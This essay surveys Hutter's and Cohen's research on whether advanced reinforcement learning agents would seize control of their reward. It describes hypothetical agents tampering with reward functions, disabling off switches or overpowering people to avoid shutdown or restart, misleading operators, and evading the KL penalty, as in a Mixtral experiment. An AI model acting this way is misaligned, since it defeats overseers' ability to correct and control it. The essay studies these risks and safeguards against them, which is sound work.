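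In an equally stark article in The Conversation, Hutter and his co-authors argue that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent, subject to "a handful of plausible assumptions". They suggest that governments might ban AI agents that use large amounts of computing power to make long-term plans in any setting with people in it. They add that so few groups were trying to build such agents that it might be possible to persuade them to do something safer. In 2012 Hutter had thought that preventing AGI research would be politically very difficult, and he hadn't said whether he wanted to prevent it.

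Cohen's best-known remark is that "an existential catastrophe is not just possible, but likely". BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will 'Likely' Eliminate Humanity* includes his qualification, "under the conditions we have identified". With that qualification, the remark goes little further than the paper's conclusion, which Hutter signed. Cohen went further on Hear This Idea, saying he considers this outcome likely in practice, though he thought it might take decades. Neither the paper's conclusion nor the article commits Hutter to that view.

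The headlines about a DeepMind researcher had some basis, because the paper listed Hutter under both DeepMind and ANU when the story broke, according to Vice. But DeepMind said he had worked on it only for the university.

Hutter seems to have been more cautious about the last steps of the argument when speaking for himself. In a 2024 keynote on the safety of ASI, he again compared reward intervention to taking drugs. A listener in the forum thread *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter* reports that, 28 minutes in, Hutter cited a theorem that an unconstrained AGI would inevitably intervene in its reward, then offered a conjecture for ambitious PhD students to prove or disprove, that the agent would go on protecting itself and acquiring power afterwards. The condensed transcript in the same thread omits the remark, so the only evidence for it is this listener's account. If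 it is accurate, then two years after the paper Hutter regarded continued self-protection and power-seeking as plausible but unproved.

The listener prefers a more optimistic conjecture, in which the agent alters itself until it needs almost no resources to feel rewarded and then effectively stops. Cohen answered a similar suggestion by saying that an agent in that state would still expect people to shut it down, so it would first make sure they couldn't. His answer holds only if the agent still cares about future reward after altering itself.

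### Do trained systems want reward?

AIXI maximizes reward by definition. Companies instead train AI systems by strengthening whatever behaviour scored well. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in the post "Reward is not the optimization target" that a system trained this way need not seek reward or even have a concept of it. One of Cohen's interviewers compared the process to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter without giving any of the dogs treats. The descendants would behave well, but not to get treats.

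Cohen replies that an agent facing new tasks must treat something it observes, such as the score in a video game or a user typing "perfect, that's great", as evidence of what it should be doing, and that the agent can interfere with that evidence. He also finds it hard to believe that a system could become far better than any human at getting reward without trying to get it.

Neither reply fully answers Turner. Using a score to find out what a game is about is different from wanting the score, just as people can know how good heroin would feel and still refuse it. Evolution counts against Cohen's second reply, since it selected humans for having descendants and most people don't make that their aim. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and had no time to prepare people for sperm banks, whereas a training program can simulate unfamiliar situations and quickly weed out behaviour that earns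 less. That is a reasonable prediction about future training methods, but it means researchers have to check the assumption for each system.

Even if Turner's objection is right, an agent might still take control of its reward for a different reason. His post includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the AI's values.

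### Reward as a way of teaching

In 2026, a reader of AIXI Labs' launch announcement raised another objection. Developers use reward to teach a system what they want, so an agent that takes control of the reward signal instead of learning this is useless to them. The reader argued that developers have therefore settled on training methods that avoid this problem. They first train a model on a huge body of text, which makes it easier to predict how the model will generalize. They then apply reinforcement learning in short episodes, with a fairly secure reward channel and results that are easy to judge. The reader doesn't expect developers to abandon these methods for ones that are worse at teaching a system what they want.

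This describes well why current systems mostly do what people ask. Cohen accepts that the argument doesn't apply to short-sighted agents, because an experiment takes up too much of the time they care about. But he warns that if an agent cares only about reward until a timer runs out, what matters is how long it would need to break the timer, which may be much less time than it would need to take over the world.

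The objection is weaker as a prediction, because developers have a commercial reason to lengthen the episodes. A system that can manage a project for months is worth more than one that answers a question. Longer projects are also harder to judge, so it becomes harder to keep the lesson effective as the agent's reasons to intervene get stronger. Replacing reward with human example doesn't remove the ambiguity. An agent that infers people's goals from their recorded actions may conclude that they acted to improve the world, or to produce the recording. People face the same ambiguity and still learn what others want, which suggests that a suitable built-in bias can solve the problem. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning*, studied when an agent has a reason to tamper.

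### How far language models meet the assumptions

A language model agent that tried to find out how its work is scored would be acting much as the 2022 paper predicts for an agent that tries to work out where its reward comes from. But an agent could do this because it is trying to do the task well, and learning how the score works is very different from taking control of it and defending that control forever.

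Comparing how often different systems cheat would provide better evidence. If reinforcement learning automatically produced agents that put the score above the task, systems trained that way should cheat at similar rates. A wide spread would support Turner's view that a system's goals depend on the details of its training. A low rate would be weaker evidence, since an agent that puts the score first would also refrain from cheating if it expected people to catch it.

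Language models can already form hypotheses about how people will judge their work, which is much of what the first assumption requires. An agent with access to a computer can often test its ideas with little effort, although short episodes limit what it gains by doing so. It is less clear whether the models plan rationally enough to seek out such tests for the sake of future reward. The assumption about bias is the most doubtful, because a model that has read a vast amount of human writing starts with a strong idea of what people mean by a request, and that may favour the world hypothesis by far more than 13 bits. Nobody knows whether there is a way for a model to take over the world, and today's models are not advanced enough to win a contest with humanity. Their limited ability is the first protection that will weaken as models improve, while the bias toward what people mean could survive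 if developers learn how to preserve it.

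## Whether such an agent can be made safe, and what formal theory contributes

Hutter has responded to reward intervention by changing the agent's design and proving what the change achieves. He can do this before ASI exists because AIXI is an equation, so a researcher can alter one part of it, such as how far ahead the agent plans, and derive how the altered agent would behave.

In 2012 Hutter studied AIXI mainly to predict what competition would produce, but he later studied control as a subject of its own. The Future of Life Institute's *The Control Problem for Universal AI* (2023) lists a \$276,000 grant with Hutter as primary investigator. In the abstract he describes the problem of controlling a superintelligent agent as "what might be the 21st century's most significant existential risk". The institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks, published the abstract in February 2023,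 but Hutter probably wrote it years earlier, since it presents his theory as the work of "the last decade". Grant applicants have a reason to stress the funder's concerns, but the words are his own and are stronger than anything in the 2012 essay.

The abstract also lists four gaps in the theory: AIXI doesn't model itself reliably, it deals with only one agent, it doesn't explore safely, and researchers have a poor understanding of how to give it goals that match human values. Hutter's 2025 paper with Wyeth on agents that are part of their environment shows that the self-modeling gap is still open.

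The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) defends studying safety early by comparing it to earthquake-proofing, which a city may require even if an earthquake is unlikely. Everitt, Lea and Hutter also argue that if two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the one with the higher Legg-Hutter intelligence score will typically get its way. Good goals won't appear automatically as a system gets smarter, so designers have to build them in. The researcher Eric Drexler argued that specialised AI tools could together become superhuman without any agent that plans for the long term. The review counters that general agents are so useful that competing developers may build them anyway.

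In 2020 Hutter explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast why training by reward and punishment might stop working. He gave the example of a household robot whose owner rewards it for washing the dishes well and punishes it for washing them badly. He expected this to work reasonably well while the robot remained below human level. He compared it to raising children, who are fairly easy to control when they are small. As they grow up, he said, "the reward technique doesn't work so well anymore". He did not offer a solution in the interview.

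Hutter's 2024 keynote mostly surveyed possible solutions. He said that if people cannot put a technical subject into equations, something may be wrong with how they talk about it, and that AIXI is possibly still the only model of ASI precise enough to study rigorously. He set aside economic and political risks but included the agent's own safety, in case it becomes conscious. His 2024 textbook also has a chapter on safety.

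### Judging plans by the current reward function

A reward function is the rule, usually a computer program, that turns the state of the world into a reward. An ordinary agent judges a plan by the rewards it will receive, including any it gets by rewriting the rule. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose that the agent instead judge every plan by the rule in force when it makes the plan.

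Suppose an agent scores 1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock, and it can reach one diamond and three rocks. If it first rewrites the rule so that rocks also score 1, it can deliver all four objects for a reward of 4. The redesigned agent leaves the rule alone because it judges plans by the current rule, under which that plan scores 1 − 3 = −2 and delivering only the diamond scores 1. In an experiment with a similar puzzle, the ordinary agent tampered with the rule and collected more reward, but the redesigned agent was much better at collecting diamonds.

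Everitt and colleagues considered a case where the user wants to correct a faulty rule, which rewards the agent for gathering rocks until it passes the user, who fixes the rule. An agent that takes into account how a new rule would change its later behaviour avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that plans as if the current rule would govern all its later choices has no reason to avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds. The second agent is easier to correct, but it also won't protect a good rule from accidents.

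The proof for the second version assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world, and that the agent's reward function does not directly affect the world. The second assumption fails if others can see the function, because the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Everitt and colleagues accept that real situations often won't fully satisfy the assumptions.

A bigger limitation is that the agent needs a reward function it can consult. In the 2022 argument, the agent receives only a number and has to guess where it comes from. Nobody knows how to write a program that measures how good the world is. Even without changing the program, the agent might also feed it false information, which Everitt and colleagues treat as a separate problem with its own remedies.

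### Assuming the worst and asking a mentor

Most theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from its mistakes. In 2020, Hutter gave the counterexample of a driver whose one second of inattention ruins the rest of his life. An agent that learns by trial and error may eventually do something it cannot undo.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that avoids this. It ranks its hypotheses about the world by credence and keeps the top ones until they cover a set share of its total credence, say 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case among those hypotheses. The agent also has a mentor, which is a human or a trusted policy. It lets the mentor decide if it suspects the mentor could do much better than this worst case, or if every plan has a worst case of zero.

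For any event that has never happened, such as the agent disabling its own off switch, one hypothesis is that the world works exactly as it seems to, except that all reward stops forever once the event occurs. No observation can refute this hypothesis before the event. As long as the agent keeps it on the list, causing the event has a worst case of zero reward, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad, or even be able to describe them.

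The list may have to be very long. Suppose the agent initially gives the true hypothesis a 50% probability, and the version in which reward stops takes ten more bits to write down. That version's weight is about a thousandth as large, or 0.05%. The probability that the agent ever causes the event on its own initiative is at most the share of belief it ignores divided by this weight. To keep that probability below 1%, the agent can ignore only 0.0005% of its belief.

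Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also earn more than the mentor. For example, if the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

The safety proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and that the event to be avoided is simple enough for the agent to detect using them. It covers only catastrophes that the mentor would never cause. The agent would need far too much computation to run, and the results about matching the mentor don't specify how long matching takes. The agent's caution also applies to good events, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent would be as reluctant to be the first to cure a disease as to disable its off switch.

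### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, by Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent designed to have no motive to seek power in the outside world. The computer running the agent sits in a sealed room with an operator, who reads its answers on a screen, types replies and gives rewards. The agent is designed to maximize only the reward it receives in the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so that reward is fixed before the agent's actions can affect the outside world.

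Cohen and his co-authors noticed a gap in this reasoning, which is the same ambiguity as in the 2022 argument. The agent might take its reward to be the number stored in the computer's memory instead of the number the operator enters. It might then trick the operator into starting something outside that later alters the memory.

Their remedy is to give less weight to hypotheses that need more memory during an episode. A hypothesis in which outside events affect the episode's reward has to simulate the outside world during the episode, whereas the true hypothesis can leave it frozen until the door opens. With a strong enough penalty, the agent will very probably settle on harmless hypotheses eventually.

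The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the true hypothesis does. The paper's evidence is that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks. This is weak support for a claim about models of the whole world. The proof also gives no bound on when the guarantee starts to hold, so the guarantee does not cover the early episodes.

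The agent also earns reward for convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is correct. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter don't consider this an existential danger, because people can experiment until the system works, for example by asking the agent in the next episode to find flaws in its previous proposal. A persuasive wrong answer can still do harm if the operator acts on it outside the room.

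### An agent that prefers to stop

In AIXI's equations, the probabilities of all possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) interprets the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. A dead agent receives no more reward, so death has a value of 0.

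Suppose an agent expects a reward of −0.2 per step for the next 100 steps, a total of −20. Death is worth 0, so the agent prefers to die. If every reward it receives while alive is raised by 1, it expects 0.8 per step, or 80 in total, and prefers to stay alive. In standard reinforcement learning, adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's preferences, because all plans gain equally. Here it does, because the value of death stays at 0.

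Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a safeguard. If all rewards lie between −1 and 0, a weak agent that can't shut itself down will work to keep its losses small, and an agent that can will do so. The safeguard needs no explicit rule that a clever agent could get around. In the 2024 keynote, Hutter described an agent with these rewards as performing well while it is below human level and preferring to stop once it is superhuman.

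But the result does not connect the agent's ability to shut itself down with its ability to do harm. Designers would have to make the off switch hard enough to reach that the agent does some work first, but easy enough that it stops before it becomes dangerous. The proof also covers only an agent that already knows its environment and can end its life immediately and with certainty. AIXI has to learn its environment, and Martin and colleagues showed that it becomes increasingly confident that its course of action is safe, whatever the real danger, because it observes only the occasions on which it survived.

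The forum post *Has anyone reviewed Marcus Hutter's ASI Safety via suicide?*, whose author disclaims expertise in AI safety, raises another objection. People built the agent to do a job and may restart it if it dies, so it might overpower them before killing itself. Suppose a restarted agent would have to work for 10,000 steps at a reward of −0.2 each, for a total of −2,000. If overpowering people takes 100 steps and brings a total reward of −20, it is the better plan whenever the chance of a restart is above 1%. This assumes that the agent expects to win and counts the restarted system's rewards as its own. The problem doesn't arise in the formal model because death is permanent there, but designers can't guarantee that in practice. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

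The same post adds that a system that stops when it becomes superhuman does not prevent another company from building one that keeps going.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers of language models already use a simpler safeguard. During reinforcement learning, they penalise the model for behaving too differently from the predictor of human text it started as. The penalty, called the KL divergence, measures how unlikely the new behaviour would be under the old model. If the new model always does something the old one would do once in 22,000 times, the penalty is about 10 nats.

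*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which Hutter co-wrote with Cohen, Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell, showed why this could fail for an advanced agent. An ideal predictor of human behaviour can't rule out the hypothesis that people will act as they always have until some unprecedented event, and then do whatever brings the most reward. The agent can therefore wait for such an event and then pursue reward with little penalty, even if no human would ever behave that way. In the 2020 design, by contrast, a hypothesis that nobody could refute made the agent cautious.

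If the hypothesis takes 14 extra bits to write down, the penalty is at most 14 bits, or just under 10 nats, and it applies only once, however long the agent then acts. More training data helps extremely slowly, because even a huge dataset leaves out simple events.

To test part of this argument, Cohen and colleagues trained the language model Mixtral to play a teacher, rewarding it for positive replies from a simulated student. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5. When the total penalty for departing from the original model could reach 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student mostly stayed silent too. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher still used nearly all of its allowance to move toward silence. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include such a teacher. Another language model, comparing transcripts,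 chose the original model over the 20-nat version about 89% of the time.

The experiment confirmed that an agent can switch a real language model to simple, inhuman behaviour at a small penalty. This is good evidence that a theory of ideal predictors can reveal weaknesses in real systems, although a silent teacher is far from a catastrophe and the experiment didn't test whether reward-maximizing behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem also requires.

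The proposed remedy is a pessimistic predictor, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its credible hypotheses assigns and asks for help when this leaves too little to choose from. An agent that stays close to this predictor stays at least as close to the human it imitates. Nobody knew how to build a practical version when the paper appeared. Cohen and colleagues also concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far the agent surpasses people.

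### AIXI Labs

AIXI Labs, where Hutter is research director, works partly on putting such ideas into practice. Cole Wyeth, his co-author on the 2025 paper, founded and runs the lab, and Aram Ebtekar is the third member of the core team. The lab also aims to strengthen the technical case that ASI threatens humanity. The team expects that if controlling ASI is very hard, ordinary science will eventually produce a solid case for pausing AGI development, and it wants to make that case sooner. It does not plan to lobby directly for a pause, and says it will also publish findings that weaken the case for one.

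The other aim is to build safeguards inspired by Cohen's cautious designs for language model agents. The lab has advertised for a researcher to test whether such agents show the deceptive or power-seeking behaviour that theory predicts, and whether the safeguards work. The lab thinks success is plausible only if ASI takes somewhat longer to arrive and alignment turns out to be easy. Wyeth has become increasingly convinced that there may be little time left.

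This programme depends on real agents coming to resemble AIXI. The lab believes that agents that keep learning by reinforcement over long periods will become more like AIXI as they grow more powerful, but admits that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. However, Wyeth notes in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that AIXI has an explicit world model and planning step, which designers can modify separately, whereas reinforcement learning produces behaviour without exposing any such step.

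A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that AIXI pursues whatever goal its designers give it, so it can't show how a trained system might acquire a different one. Wyeth replied, much as Cohen does to Turner, that a system trained to succeed on long and varied tasks may well learn to pursue reward. He was not confident of this, and could imagine a system that pursued reward in training but stopped after deployment. He also expects results about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the long run, at best. He therefore hopes to carry over to real systems control methods that still work despite large errors, and doubts that the theory can give a machine exactly the right values.

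The safeguards most likely to carry over to real systems are those that developers can approximate without copying AIXI, such as rewarding only short-term results or making an agent ask for help in unfamiliar situations. Experiments will have to test whether these approximations work, because the proofs cover only the ideal versions.

Another worry is that research on AIXI could help companies build more powerful systems. A member of the lab conceded that this worry is "not entirely unfounded", since some people who had thought hard about AIXI went on to play key roles at leading AI companies, and the startup Q Labs wants to build AIXI. The lab says it studies AIXI to understand language models and won't encourage anyone to make them more like AIXI. It also argues that engineers usually develop new capabilities before theorists can explain them.

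Hutter's history gives some reason for the worry. In 2006 he launched a €50,000 prize for compressing human knowledge, which Fridman described as a way to encourage progress toward AGI. In 2020 he raised the prize money tenfold. He told Fridman that year that his purpose in life was to find an AGI and build it, and he recommended AIXI to engineers as a source of ideas.

The lab's reply is more convincing about its proofs than about its safeguards. Companies are unlikely to gain much from a theorem about an agent they can't run, but an agent that reliably recognises when a task is beyond its abilities would be easier to sell and to trust with bigger jobs. The same member of the lab now considers coordination between people even more important than technical alignment, because without it a method for controlling ASI could become a weapon.
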